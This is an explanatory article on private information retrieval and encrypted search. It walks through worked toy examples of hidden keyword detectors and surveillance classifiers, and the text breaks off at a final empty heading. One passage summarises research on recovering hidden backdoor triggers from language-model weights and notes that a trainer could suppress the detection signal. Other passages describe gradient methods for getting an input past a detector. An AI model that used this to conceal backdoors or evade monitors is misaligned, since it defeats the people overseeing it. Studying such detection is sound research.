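# Private information retrieval and secure neural networks as ways to hide what a detector is looking for

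## What does it mean to hide what a detector is looking for?

A detector is a program or neural network that examines data and decides whether a given thing is present. Spam filters, virus scanners and classifiers that flag illegal images are all detectors. Many detectors work less well once the people they monitor know what they look for, because those people can then avoid it. Since the 1990s, cryptographers have developed methods that let a search run on a machine whose operator cannot tell what the search is for. The oldest of these methods, private information retrieval (PIR), fetches a record from a database without revealing to the server which record it was. Later methods hide the keywords of a search program or the weights of a neural network, which are the numbers adjusted in training that determine what the network responds to.

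*Private Searching on Streaming Data* (Ostrovsky and Skeith, 2007) illustrates the problem with an example from intelligence work. Analysts write a rule, often just a list of keywords, that picks the few messages worth keeping out of a huge stream of network traffic, chat and news. The rule has to stay secret, because anyone who knew it would avoid the keywords. At the time, agencies copied the whole stream into a secure environment and filtered it there. This protected the rule, but they had to pay to move and store data they would mostly throw away, and they could lose some if the transfer failed. Filtering on the routers where the data first arrives would be far cheaper, but an opponent who captured a router could get the rule too. Ostrovsky and Skeith wanted a filter that could run on those routers and provably hide the rule from an opponent who has the program and tries to reverse-engineer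 it.

### Owner, holder and what there is to hide

Every version of this problem has two parties, an owner and a holder. The owner made the detector, knows what it looks for (its criterion) and keeps any secret key. The holder has the detector's code and can read it, run it and watch it run. In the intelligence example, the agency is the owner and whoever controls the router is the holder.

The holder need not be an enemy. *Privacy-preserving Surveillance Methods using Homomorphic Encryption* (Bowditch, Abramson and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical government that puts a classifier for pro-ISIS messages on every citizen's phone. Every citizen is then a holder, and nearly all of them have done nothing wrong. The classifier is a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds. It multiplies the count of each word in a message by a weight for that word, adds up the products, and converts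 the total into a probability.

An owner may want to hide the criterion, the network's structure and weights, or the fact that the detector fired on a given input. It is possible to hide some of these without hiding the rest. In the scheme of Bowditch and colleagues, the owner encrypts the weights and the answer comes out encrypted too, but the structure is visible because the phone has to compute a weighted sum of word counts. Everybody knows what a skin-cancer app looks for, but its maker still does not want competitors to copy the weights.

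Much of the work on protecting AI models on phones and other small devices is about preventing copying. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers from 2019 to 2025 and found that about half of the defences address theft of intellectual property. Roughly a third of the attack papers concerned adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input so that the model gets it wrong, but the review found no papers on defences against them. A product sold as "model protection" may therefore not have been designed to prevent this kind of evasion.

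### What the holder can do

A claim that a detector is hidden means little unless it specifies what the holder can do. The weakest holder can only read the code and stored weights. A stronger one can also run the detector on inputs they choose and see the answers, which is called oracle access. A still stronger one can also observe the contents of memory, the instructions being executed, and how long each step takes while the detector runs. The strongest can also alter the detector, for instance by changing a weight or removing a step, and observe the effect.

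Surveys of AI security make similar distinctions. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI models that run on phones, distinguishes an input-level attacker, who controls only the data, from a model-level attacker, who can copy or change the stored model, and an execution-level attacker, who observes or interferes with the running process. Someone who owns the phone can be all three. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls an attack "black-box" if the attacker can query the model but knows nothing else about it, and "white-box" if the attacker knows everything, including the training data. Someone who holds an unprotected detector has slightly less than white-box knowledge, since the training data usually stays with the detector's owner.

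Obtaining a detector's weights is often easy. *NeuroDeX* (2025), a paper on decompiling neural networks, cites a study by Sun and colleagues in which 41% of the machine-learning apps examined did not protect their models at all, and models could still be extracted from 66% of those that did. Ordinary file encryption doesn't stop a holder who can watch the phone's memory, because the app must decrypt the model before running it. Protection against such a holder needs either hardware that keeps the phone's operator out or a way to run the detector without decrypting it.

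A holder may alter the detector to learn what it is looking for, and a good cryptographic scheme can defeat that. But secrecy does not stop a holder from disabling the detector. Bowditch and colleagues avoid this problem by stipulating that citizens cannot turn the classifier off.

### Why plain weights do not conceal a criterion

A detector's unencrypted weights can reveal what it is looking for. In a logistic regression over words, each weight belongs to one word, so a holder with the weights and the word list could sort the words by weight and see which ones count most towards a detection. A neural network's weights are harder to interpret, since nobody can look at 0.0371 in the fourth layer and see that it helps to recognise a face, but this doesn't necessarily hide the criterion without cryptography.

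With a deeper network, the holder can run the network instead of reading its weights. One way is to feed in a large collection of varied inputs and note which ones make the detector fire. A more directed way uses the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input, which anyone with the weights can compute. The gradient has one number for each part of the input, such as each pixel of an image, and that number gives how fast the output rises when the part's value increases slightly. The holder starts with random noise, shifts every pixel a little in the direction that raises the output, recomputes the gradient at the new image, and repeats. After many steps, the image contains whatever makes the detector respond most strongly.

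*Feature Visualization* (2017) applied this procedure to GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, and produced recognisable pictures of what its parts respond to. Without constraints, the procedure produces fine-grained noise that activates the network but means nothing to a person, so the holder has to constrain it, for example by blurring the image or shifting it slightly between steps. A single result can also mislead. One unit seemed to respond to the tops of dogs' heads until a more varied set of generated images, some without eyes, suggested that it responded mostly to the texture of fur. The real photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed this, and they included one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

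Someone who only wants to get one picture past the detector has less to do. They use the gradient to adjust that picture until its score drops below the threshold, possibly without ever learning what the criterion was.

Recovering what a detector is looking for is harder in text, because a word cannot change by a small amount. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) studies language models that misbehave when given a hidden trigger phrase, and so contain a detector for that phrase. In an earlier competition to recover such triggers, gradient methods found only about 16% of them on one family of models, no better than randomly sampled sentences. Khilar's method does not run the suspect model. It subtracts the weights of the public base model from those of the suspect, measures how strongly the difference acts on each token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary,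 and compares the result with the same measurement on a few harmless models trained from the same base. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the token that stood out most among 49,152 was "ledger". Across two small models, the top candidate was part of the true trigger in all 14 ordinary cases.

The method needs the base model and about five clean models related to the suspect one, which the holder of a detector trained from scratch would not have, and Khilar makes no claim for models much above a billion parameters. A trainer who knew the statistic could also suppress it without weakening the trigger, although in all eight models trained this way the trigger still ranked first at some single place in the network. Khilar also cites proofs that, in certain kinds of network, specially constructed weights can hide a trigger from any efficient examination. Plain weights can therefore sometimes hide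 what a detector is looking for, but these proofs don't cover a detector trained in the usual way, and a better method of reading its weights might reveal its target.

### Encryption, and adding numbers without seeing them

Encryption turns a message, the plaintext, into a ciphertext that only someone with the right key can turn back into the message. Public-key encryption uses a public key, which anyone may have, to encrypt and a secret key, which only the owner has, to decrypt.

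*Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1982) set the standard for good encryption: an adversary who knows the encryption algorithm and has the ciphertext should be unable to obtain any information about the plaintext. This property, now called semantic security, requires encryption to be random. Suppose a detector's secret consists of zeros and ones, and the same number always gave the same ciphertext. Someone holding the encrypted detector could encrypt a 0 and a 1 with the public key, compare the results with the detector's ciphertexts, and read the whole secret.

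Ostrovsky and Skeith extend the idea to detectors with a game. The holder names two criteria, such as two lists of keywords. The owner secretly tosses a coin to pick one, builds a detector for it, and hands over the code. The holder can run any feasible computation on the code and then guesses which criterion it contains. The holder's advantage is how far its probability of guessing correctly is from 1/2, the success rate of blind guessing. The detector is secure if every feasible strategy has a negligible advantage.

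Let k be the security parameter, which grows with the length of the key. The advantage is "negligible" if, for every fixed power c, it drops below 1/kᶜ once k is large enough. For example, 1/2ᵏ is negligible. At k = 100 it is about one in 10³⁰, while 1/k³ is one in a million. In practice, the owner can make the holder's task infeasible by modestly lengthening the key.

This is a strong guarantee, since it protects the criterion even from a holder who has already narrowed it down to two candidates. But both candidates must belong to the same class of programs, so the holder may still know that the code is a keyword search and which dictionary it uses. The guarantee also assumes that the underlying encryption is secure, which depends on some mathematical problem being hard.

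An encrypted detector is useful only if the holder's machine can compute with it while it stays encrypted. Homomorphic encryption makes this possible. Wang and Nadig (2026) define its simplest form in *Lecture 21*, notes from an MIT course, as a procedure that takes two ciphertexts and, without the secret key, produces a new ciphertext that decrypts to the sum of the two plaintexts. Ostrovsky and Skeith use such a scheme, the Paillier cryptosystem, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

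Suppose the secret key is the primes 3 and 5, and the public key is their product, 15. To encrypt a number m from 0 to 14, we pick a random r that shares no factor with 15, compute (1 + 15m) × r¹⁵, and keep the remainder after division by 15² = 225. The number 2 becomes 158 with r = 2 and 94 with r = 4, so two encryptions of the same number look unrelated. The number 3 becomes 154 with r = 4.

The holder receives only 158 and 154, multiplies them to get 24,332, and keeps the remainder after division by 225, which is 32. This is an encryption of 5 because (1 + 15 × 2) × (1 + 15 × 3) equals 1 + 15 × (2 + 3) plus a multiple of 225, which leaves no remainder. The product of the two random factors is another random factor.

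To decrypt, the owner raises 32 to the fourth power (4 is the smallest number divisible by both 3 − 1 and 5 − 1) and again keeps the remainder after dividing by 225, which is 76. This cancels the random factor and leaves the remainder of 1 + 60m. Of the numbers from 0 to 14, only m = 5 fits, since 1 + 60 × 5 = 301 = 225 + 76. Anyone can factor 15 into 3 and 5, but the product in a real key is a thousand bits or longer, and nobody is known to be able to factor it with an ordinary computer.

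Addition on encrypted values is enough for the phone's part of the logistic regression of Bowditch and colleagues. If a word occurs three times in a message, the phone multiplies that word's encrypted weight into the running product three times, which adds the weight three times to the hidden total. The owner then decrypts the total and converts it into a probability. Fully homomorphic encryption, which came later, allows any computation on encrypted values but takes much more computing power.

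### Who can read the answer

In the example, the holder ended up with 32 and couldn't tell that it stood for 5. A detector that works this way produces its answer in encrypted form, which only the owner can read. Ostrovsky and Skeith call converting a program into one like this public-key program obfuscation. It blocks testing inputs and following gradients, the two methods that work so well on plain weights, because both require the holder to see how the output changes. Bowditch and colleagues compare their classifier to an airport metal detector, which is hard to trick partly because nobody can practise on it at home. Users can try any message on this kind of detector on their own phones, but they can't see whether it was flagged.

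This has drawbacks for both the owner and the holder. The device must send every result back to the owner and cannot act on it alone, for instance by blocking a message or warning the user. The holder cannot see what the encrypted result contains. Whether these limits matter depends on the use. *EP-HDC* (2025) describes a classifier with encrypted parameters that runs on the user's own readable data and reveals its result to the server. The paper treats revealing the result as acceptable for face login, where the server makes the decision anyway, but notes that it could be a problem elsewhere.

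Plain program obfuscation is meant to hide how a program works while still letting its holder see its answers unencrypted. Ostrovsky and Skeith call this notion "much more demanding" than their own. Even perfect obfuscation leaves the holder with oracle access, meaning they can run the program on any input and see the answer. How much this reveals depends on what the detector is looking for. A holder could try inputs for a lifetime without finding a detector's secret 128-bit number, but would see a dog detector respond to the first photograph of a dog they tried.

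## How does private information retrieval hide a query from the machine that answers it?

In private information retrieval (PIR), a client fetches one record from a server's database without revealing which one. The database can be any numbered list of records. *Private Information Retrieval* (Chor, Goldreich and colleagues, 1995) introduced the problem with the example of an investor who looks up a share price and wants to keep the choice of share private. Downloading every price would hide the choice perfectly, but it takes far too much traffic if the database is large. A PIR scheme has to deliver the right record with less traffic than a full download.

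*SPIDER* (Dvir, Hale and colleagues, 2026) defines privacy with a guessing game like the one for hidden detectors, but with two records, i and j, in place of two criteria. The scheme is private if, for every pair of records, the client's query doesn't help the server guess which of the two the client chose.

Privacy can be perfect or computational. With perfect privacy, a query for record i has exactly the same probability distribution as a query for record j, so even unlimited computing power is no help to the server. Computational privacy covers only servers with realistic computing power. Let A be any program that runs in feasible time, reads the query and outputs 0 or 1. Mahdavi, Diaa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *ZipPIR*, require that

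|Pr[A(query for i) = 1] − Pr[A(query for j) = 1]| ≤ ε

for every i and j, where ε is negligible.

### Two servers and four bits

The original scheme of Chor and colleagues puts copies of the database on two servers whose operators do not share information with each other. Suppose the database is the four bits 1, 0, 1, 1 and the client wants the third. The client tosses a coin for each position to pick a random set of positions, say {1, 4}, and sends that set to the first server. It then sends the second server the same set, but with position 3 added if it was absent or removed if it was present, which here gives {1, 3, 4}.

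Each server replies with the exclusive-or (XOR) of the bits at the positions it received, which is 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The first server's bits include two ones, so it replies 0. The second server's include three, so it replies 1. The client takes the XOR of the two replies and gets 1, which is the bit at position 3, because the bits at positions 1 and 4 went into both replies and cancelled out, while the bit at position 3 went into only one.

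The first server receives a set chosen entirely by coin tosses. The second receives the same set with one position switched, which is also a random set. Whichever bit the client wants, each server is equally likely to receive any of the 16 possible sets, so the privacy is perfect and doesn't depend on any mathematical problem being hard.

This privacy depends on the operators not comparing their queries. If they compare {1, 4} with {1, 3, 4}, they can see that the client wanted position 3. Chor and colleagues argue that a company selling private access would not risk this, since getting caught would be like a bank getting caught in fraud. They advise against relying on this when a user has more to lose than the operators do. Other schemes spread the query over more servers and stay private if up to a fixed number of them collude, as Zhang (2025) explains in *A Unified Framework for Constructing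 Information-Theoretic Private Information Retrieval*. These schemes don't help much when a detector has to search one particular machine, because whoever controls that machine would probably also control any copy of its data.

The four-bit scheme also saves no traffic, since specifying a random subset of n positions takes n bits. Chor and colleagues fix this by rearranging the database. A database of about a billion bits can form a square with 32,768 rows and 32,768 columns. The client uses the scheme to pick a column, and each server applies the set it receives to every row and returns one bit per row. The total traffic is about 131,000 bits. A similar method using a cube reduces it to about 12,300.

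### One server and a list of encrypted numbers

Chor and colleagues proved that a single server can provide perfect privacy only if the client and server exchange at least as many bits as the database contains. Kushilevitz and Ostrovsky avoided this limit in 1997 by settling for computational privacy. Their scheme used Goldwasser-Micali encryption, which is secure if it is hard to tell which numbers are squares modulo a product of two unknown primes. Ostrovsky and Skeith show in *A Survey of Single-Database PIR* (2007) that the same design works with many other encryption schemes that allow addition on encrypted values.

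Suppose the database is (7, 2, 9, 4) and the client wants the third record. It encrypts the numbers 0, 0, 1, 0 separately and sends the four ciphertexts. The server multiplies each encrypted number by the record in the same position and adds up the results:

7 × 0 + 2 × 0 + 9 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 9.

The server does all this without decrypting anything. The encryption only needs to allow addition, since multiplying by 7 is repeated addition. The result is an encryption of 9, which only the client can read.

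If a server could distinguish a query for the third record from a query for the first, it could also distinguish an encrypted 1 from an encrypted 0, which semantic security rules out.

A list with one ciphertext per record is longer than the database if the records are small. The square arrangement also solves this problem, because the client sends one ciphertext per column and gets back one per row, of which it needs only one. Kushilevitz and Ostrovsky reduced the traffic further, to less than any fixed power of n, such as n^0.01, once n is large enough. Later schemes need about (log n)² bits, times a factor that depends on the security level.

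### Encryption with small errors

Most recent PIR schemes use encryption based on learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving linear equations that contain small random errors. LWE makes the server's work much faster because the server only multiplies and adds numbers that fit in a processor's registers. With Paillier encryption, used in the previous section's worked example, the server has to raise numbers hundreds of digits long to powers.

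In a toy version, we do all arithmetic modulo 64, keeping only the remainder after division by 64. The secret key is the pair (3, 5), and a message is a number from 0 to 3. To encrypt the message 2, we pick a random pair, say (10, 7), and a small random error, say 1. We multiply the message by 16, so that different messages end up far apart, and compute

b = 10 × 3 + 7 × 5 + 16 × 2 + 1 = 98,

which leaves 34. The ciphertext is the pair (10, 7) together with 34.

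To decrypt, we use the key to compute 10 × 3 + 7 × 5 = 65 and subtract it from 34. This gives −31, which is 33 modulo 64. Dividing by 16 gives about 2.06, and rounding gives 2. Rounding removes any error smaller than 8, which is half the distance between adjacent messages.

The errors protect the key. Without them, someone who knew the messages in two ciphertexts would usually have two exact equations in two unknowns and could find the key with school algebra. With errors, the equations are only roughly true, and combining many of them to eliminate unknowns makes the errors grow until they obscure the answer. A key as short as (3, 5) is still insecure because a computer can try all 4,096 possibilities. Mahdavi and colleagues use a key of 1,400 numbers, each 0 or 1, and work modulo 2³², about 4.3 billion.

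Adding two ciphertexts part by part adds their messages, but it also adds their errors. Multiplying our toy ciphertext by 9 would raise its error from 1 to 9, and the result would decrypt to the wrong message. So the toy scheme couldn't search the database (7, 2, 9, 4), even if its messages could be as large as 9. A real scheme needs a modulus large enough to hold the errors that build up over thousands of multiplications and additions.

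### Why the server has to read everything

If the server answered a query without reading record 5, whoever runs it could tell that the client didn't want record 5. Beimel, Ishai and Malkin (2004) used this observation in *Reducing the Servers' Computation in Private Information Retrieval* to prove that servers storing only the database must together read at least n bits per query on average, where n is the size of the database. This made PIR look impractical for years. Zhang recalls a study in which Sion and Carbunar concluded that single-server PIR on real hardware would be orders of magnitude slower than sending the client the whole database.

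Beimel and colleagues also found that the servers can get around the limit by doing some work before any query arrives. They store extra values that each depend on many records, so reading only a few of these values doesn't rule out any record as the one requested. In the two-server scheme, for example, each server can divide the database into small blocks and store the XOR of every possible subset of each block. It can then answer a query by looking up one stored bit per block. For a database of about a million bits in blocks of 20, each server reads about 52,000 stored bits per query instead of about half a million. But the tables for this 128-kilobyte database take up nearly 7 gigabytes.

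Doubly efficient PIR reduces the work of answering a query much further, using a single server. The server prepares the database once, without involving any client, and can then answer every client's queries by reading a small part of the prepared data. According to Nautilus, the cryptographer Daniel Wichs began trying to prove around 2011 that no such scheme could exist. In 2023 he built one with Wei-Kai Lin and Ethan Mook. They write the database as a polynomial and precompute tables that make the polynomial quick to evaluate. The query is an encrypted point, and the polynomial's value at that point is the encrypted record.

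The savings in that scheme appeared only for impossibly large databases. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Making Doubly-Efficient PIR Practical* that even an improved version from 2025 needed 733 terabytes of server storage for a database of 8.4 million entries. Their own scheme needs 171 gigabytes for a database of that size and answers a batch of 5,461 queries in 112 seconds. That averages 21 milliseconds per query, but only when someone makes thousands of queries at once.

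The client can do the preparation instead. In the scheme of Dvir and colleagues, the client reads through the whole database once and stores hints. Each hint is a random list of record numbers and the bitwise XOR of those records. Suppose one hint covers records 2, 5 and 9, and the client later wants record 5. It asks the server for the XOR of records 2 and 9, then XORs the reply with the stored value to get record 5.

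If the lists never contained repeats, the server would learn from this that the client didn't want record 2 or 9. Dvir and colleagues therefore allow a record to appear more than once in a list. A request for record 5 can then include another 5, and every shortened list is equally likely whichever record the client removed. The client can use each hint only once, since the server could compare two requests made from the same list. For a database of n records, the server handles only about √n of them per query.

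### What a query costs now

Mahdavi and colleagues compared several kinds of single-server PIR on a 1-gigabyte database. Throughput here is the database size divided by the time the server takes to answer one query.

| Scheme | Stored by the client | Traffic before the first query | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemes with a separate set of keys for each client | a secret key | 600 KB to 13 MB | under 1 GB/s |
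| Stateful PIR (an early scheme with client storage) | 1 MB | 1 GB | under 500 MB/s |
| SimplePIR | 128 MB | 128 MB | 10 GB/s |
| Piano | 66 MB | 1 GB | 126 GB/s |
| ZipPIR | a secret key | 400 bytes | 3 GB/s |

Piano, like the scheme of Dvir and colleagues, has the client read the whole database in advance. Its server then reads only a small part of the database per query, which is why its throughput is so high. SimplePIR's server reads the whole database for each query, but SimplePIR reduces the work per query by using the same random numbers, such as the (10, 7) of the toy example, in every client's LWE ciphertexts. The server can therefore combine these numbers with the database in advance. Clients need the result, a 128-megabyte hint, to decrypt their answers, and they have to download a new one whenever the database changes.

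ZipPIR removes this download by having the server do part of the decryption. The step that subtracts 65 from 34 in the toy example uses only addition and multiplication by known numbers, so the server can do it on an LWE key that the client has encrypted with Paillier. The client then gets back one small ciphertext instead of a large hint. Paillier is slow, but the server can do the slow part while idle, before a query arrives. The server must store about 120 kilobytes for each future query from each client and recompute this if the database changes. Answering a query then takes 339 milliseconds, and the query and answer together total 889 kilobytes. YPIR, the fastest earlier scheme in the paper's tests that needs no client storage, took 515 milliseconds.

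Newer systems are much faster, mainly because they use hardware built for multiplying matrices. The system in *From Lattices to Tensor Cores* (Sabhnani and Wu, 2026) answers a query to a 4-gigabyte database in 8.2 milliseconds on graphics processors. Answering many clients together saves even more time, because a single pass through the database can serve all of them. One graphics processor handles 128 queries in 21 milliseconds, or 0.16 milliseconds each. Sabhnani and Wu estimate that private lookups in the text of English Wikipedia would cost 20 cents of computing per million queries.

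Kim (2026), in *High-Throughput Private Information Retrieval with on-CPU Accelerators*, gets similar gains from an ordinary server processor with a built-in matrix unit. On a 1-gigabyte database, his system, AltoPIR, answers a single query in 13.9 milliseconds using 16 cores, and about 2,000 queries per second in batches. The fastest earlier processor-based scheme he tested answered 83 per second. A graphics processor was still three to five times faster than AltoPIR, but it couldn't hold the 32- and 64-gigabyte databases in memory.

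These speeds make PIR practical for databases of many gigabytes, though it still requires far more communication and computation than an ordinary lookup. Kim's client exchanges 304 kilobytes with the server to fetch a 32-kilobyte record, and the server has to process all 32,768 records.

### What PIR leaves exposed

PIR hides the question but not the database, which the server holds in readable form and the usual definition treats as public. The server can also see who is asking, when and how often. If some questions take more requests than others, the number of requests can reveal something about the question. Kim's system for checking web links against a list of unsafe sites avoids this by always sending six requests, adding random ones if a link needs fewer.

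PIR alone does not protect a neural network, because it hides a position in a list, whereas a network combines its whole input with thousands or millions of weights. The arithmetic is related, however. If encrypted word weights replace the 0, 0, 1, 0 and word counts serve as the records, the server does the same calculation that the phone does in Bowditch and colleagues' scheme.

The scheme hides the query from the server, but it doesn't hide the other records from the client. In the square arrangement, even an honest client who wants one record receives a whole column of them. With the database (7, 2, 9, 4), a dishonest client could send encryptions of 1000, 100, 10 and 1 instead of 0, 0, 1 and 0. If the encryption has room for numbers that large, the answer decrypts to 7294, which is the entire database, and the server can't tell this query from an honest one.

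Symmetric PIR prevents this by limiting the client to the one item it asked for. Gertner and colleagues introduced it in 1998, with multi-server schemes that increase traffic only by a factor of about log n. Ostrovsky and Skeith explain that single-server symmetric PIR is the same as 1-out-of-n oblivious transfer, in which a receiver gets one of a sender's n secrets and the sender doesn't learn which. Naor and Pinkas showed how to build symmetric PIR from any single-server PIR scheme by running that scheme once and adding about log n small exchanges, in each of which the client obtains one of two secrets.

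Symmetric PIR rules out some of the shortcuts described above. For example, a client with plenty of storage can't keep a readable copy of the database, because that would violate the privacy of the data, as *Lower Bounds for PIR with Preprocessing from Blackbox Cryptography* (2026) notes.

Most of these schemes also assume that the server follows the protocol. Clients need separate defences, such as authenticated PIR, against a server that alters the data or returns a wrong answer.

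### From numbered records to keywords

So far the client has known the number of the record it wants. Keyword PIR is for a client that has a search word but doesn't know where it is in the database, or whether it is there at all. Freedman, Ishai and colleagues (2005), in *Keyword Search and Oblivious Pseudorandom Functions*, define it for a database of keyword-record pairs. The client supplies a search word and receives the matching record, or a special symbol if there isn't one.

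Ordinary PIR can look up a record by keyword if the keyword determines where the record is stored. A public hash function, which turns any word into a number, can assign each keyword and its record to a position. The client applies the same function to its search word and privately fetches whatever is stored there. Different words can be assigned the same position, so Kim describes a version that uses two hash functions and stores each pair at one of two possible positions. The client fetches the contents of both positions, whether or not the word is present.

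Kim tested private password checks on a database of hashes of 2.07 billion leaked passwords, divided into 131,072 buckets of 88 kilobytes each. The client fetches the bucket that would contain its password's hash and looks for the hash there. Existing services instead ask the client for the first part of the hash, which can help an attacker guess the password.

Freedman and colleagues also give a method that compares keywords under encryption and protects the database as well. Suppose the server has the keywords 2 and 5, with the records 3 and 6. It adds a 0 to the end of each record as a marker, making them 30 and 60. It then picks a random number, say 8, and forms the polynomial

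8 × (w − 2)(w − 5) + 10w + 10 = 8w² − 46w + 90.

The first part is zero when w is one of the keywords, which leaves 30 for w = 2 and 60 for w = 5.

A client searching for 5 sends encryptions of 5 and 25, the values of w and w². The server multiplies the encrypted 25 by 8 and the encrypted 5 by −46, adds these to 90, and gets an encryption of 60. The client decrypts it. The final 0 marks a match, and the 6 before it is the record. A search for 4 gives 34, which doesn't end in 0, so there is no match. The random multiplier scrambles the result of a failed search, so the client learns nothing about the keywords the server has. In a real scheme the marker is much longer than one digit, which makes false matches very rare. For larger databases, Freedman and colleagues divide the pairs among many polynomials. With n pairs and √n polynomials, the client sends about √n ciphertexts and receives about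 √n back.

This is already a simple detector with a hidden criterion. The owner is the client, the searched machine is the server, and the criterion is the search word. The machine's operator can watch the whole calculation without finding out what the word was or whether the database contained it. Protecting the database matters more here than in a lookup of share prices, since the searched machine may hold somebody's private messages. Schemes in which the client first reads the whole database are therefore no use for a detector, because they would give the owner all the data.

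Keyword PIR has two big limitations as a detector: it finds only exact matches, and it searches an existing database, whereas the routers in Ostrovsky and Skeith's intelligence example handle messages that keep arriving. In the basic single-server scheme, however, a query doesn't depend on the contents of the database. A machine could keep the encrypted list (0, 0, 1, 0) and apply it to each new set of four records, picking out the third every time without its operator knowing which one. Ostrovsky and Skeith describe publishing such a query as part of a public key, so that anyone who encrypts a message with the key passes on only one hidden part of the message. Private stream searching extends this idea to programs that pick out whole documents containing hidden keywords.

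## How can a search program run on someone else's computer without revealing its keywords?

Ostrovsky and Skeith published the first solution in 2005. Their program reads documents one at a time as they arrive and saves a copy of each one that contains at least one secret keyword. The computer's owner runs the whole program but can't tell which words it searches for or which documents it saves. The program stays the same size however long the stream is, whereas earlier forms of keyword PIR needed an upper limit on database size before the client could write a query.

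### What the program has to guarantee

Ostrovsky and Skeith define public-key program obfuscation for a class of programs, such as all searches for a set of words from one dictionary. A compiler takes a program f from the class and produces two new programs, F and Decrypt. The owner gives F to the holder and keeps Decrypt. For every input x,

Decrypt(F(x)) = f(x),

except with negligible probability.

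F can be longer than f, and its output longer than f's output, but only by factors that grow no faster than a fixed power of the sizes involved. Without the limit on output, F could encrypt its entire input and send it to the owner, who would run f on their own computer. That would hide f perfectly, but it would require copying the whole stream, which the owner wanted to avoid.

Privacy means that an adversary has only a negligible advantage in the guessing game described earlier, in which it names any two programs from the class, receives F for one of them, and guesses which one. In a stronger version, the adversary also gets the public key, and the decrypted output must reveal nothing about f beyond f(x). This matters if the owner shows decrypted results to someone else.

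Single-server PIR is a special case in which every program in the class returns one numbered record. The known proofs that no compiler can obfuscate every program don't apply here, because they concern programs whose holder can read the output.

### A search with six words

Ostrovsky and Skeith used Paillier encryption, in which multiplying two ciphertexts adds the numbers inside them, to build a compiler for keyword searches. Suppose the public dictionary has six words: anchor, bridge, cargo, ferry, market and tunnel, and the secret keywords are "cargo" and "ferry". The owner writes a 1 for each keyword and a 0 for every other word. This gives 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, and the owner encrypts each number separately. The holder receives this encrypted list, the public key and a buffer in which each place starts with two encrypted zeros.

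The first document is "The ferry took cargo to market", and we represent it by the number 12. (Any text on a computer is already a string of bits, which the program can treat as one large number.) The program looks up the document's three dictionary words in the encrypted list and multiplies their ciphertexts, which adds the hidden numbers:

1 + 1 + 0 = 2.

The result is an encryption of c, the number of different keywords in the document, which here is 2. The program raises this ciphertext to the power of the document, here the number 12, which gives an encryption of 2 × 12 = 24. It then adds the encrypted pair (2, 24), or in general (c, c × document), to a random place in the buffer. The owner decrypts that place, gets (2, 24), and divides 24 by 2 to recover 12.

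The next document, "The bridge is near the market", represented by 7, contains no keywords, so c is 0 and the pair is (0, 0). Adding this pair doesn't change the buffer's hidden contents. The ciphertexts still change, and because an encrypted 0 looks like any other ciphertext, the holder sees the same kind of change whether or not a document matches.

With real documents, c × document can exceed the largest number the encryption can hold, in which case it wraps around. The owner can still undo the multiplication, because c is smaller than both secret primes and so shares no factor with their product.

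### When two documents land in the same place

Suppose a third document, represented by 9, contains one keyword, "cargo". Its pair is (1, 9). If the program adds this pair to the place that already holds (2, 24), the owner decrypts (3, 33), divides 33 by 3, and gets 11, which represents a document that was never in the stream.

To detect such collisions, the program attaches a mark to each document. The mark is divided into groups of three positions, and the program randomly picks one position in each group. The owner accepts a document only if exactly one position in every group is in use. Two colliding documents pass this test only if they have the same mark. With 20 groups, the chance of this is 1 in 3²⁰, or about 1 in 3.5 billion.

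To avoid losing documents, the program adds each one to several random places in the buffer. Let m be the number of matching documents the owner expects and γ the number of copies of each. The buffer has 2γm places, so even when it holds all m documents, each copy has a better than 60% chance of having a place to itself. Ostrovsky and Skeith show that the chance of losing any document is below m/2ᵞ. For 100 documents and 13 copies of each, this bound is about 1.2%, but the buffer takes up about 50 times as much space as the documents.

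The owner has to choose the buffer's size in advance, because a buffer that grew with each match would reveal the matches to the holder. If more documents match than expected, collisions can destroy most of them. One remedy is to use several buffers. The first receives every document, the second receives each document with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/4, and so on. Even after a large overflow, one of the later buffers should hold a readable sample.

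The program can also keep an encrypted running total of c, so the owner can tell whether the buffer may have overflowed. Ostrovsky and Skeith warn against using this total to decide when to collect the buffer. If the owner always collected it soon after a burst of documents about ferries, the holder could infer that the program was searching for documents about ferries.

### Why watching the program doesn't help

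An ordinary search program contains a step such as "if the document contains 'cargo', save it". Anyone who reads the code can see the word, and anyone who watches the program run can see when it saves a document. Encrypting only the word wouldn't hide it, because the computer's owner could feed in documents and note which ones the program saved.

The hidden search follows the same steps for every document. It looks up the document's words, multiplies their ciphertexts, raises the product to a power and adds both values to random places. These steps depend on the document, the public dictionary and random numbers, but never on whether a word is a keyword. The holder can see that the program used the entry for "cargo", but the program uses that entry for every document containing "cargo", whatever the keywords are.

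Ostrovsky and Skeith prove that anyone who could tell two such programs apart could also break Paillier encryption. Suppose an adversary wins the guessing game 60% of the time. Someone who wants to know whether a Paillier ciphertext contains 0 or 1 could use this adversary to find out. The adversary names two sets of keywords, and the person chooses one at random and builds the search program with copies of the ciphertext in the keywords' entries, re-randomising each copy so that no two look alike.

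If the ciphertext contains a 1, the program searches for the keywords, and the adversary guesses the right set 60% of the time. If it contains a 0, the program searches for nothing, and the adversary is right half the time. Guessing 1 when the adversary is right and 0 otherwise therefore gives the correct answer 55% of the time. If Paillier encryption is semantically secure, no such advantage is possible, so the adversary can't exist. The proof covers every way of studying the program, including running it on chosen documents, because the holder has only the code and the public key.

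### Size and speed

The encrypted list accounts for most of the program's size. With a 1,024-bit key, each Paillier ciphertext takes 256 bytes, so a dictionary of 100,000 words needs about 26 megabytes. The slowest step is raising the encrypted count to the power of the document, which took less than 0.03 seconds on a 2-gigahertz Pentium processor. The program must split a long document into blocks and repeat this step for each one.

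Ostrovsky and Skeith also describe a much shorter program that replaces the encrypted list with compact PIR queries, one per keyword. For each document, the program makes a table showing which dictionary words are present, and each query privately reads one entry. The program's size grows only with a power of the logarithm of the dictionary's size. However, each query must process the whole dictionary for every document, and the owner must publish an upper limit on the number of keywords.

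### What the holder can still see

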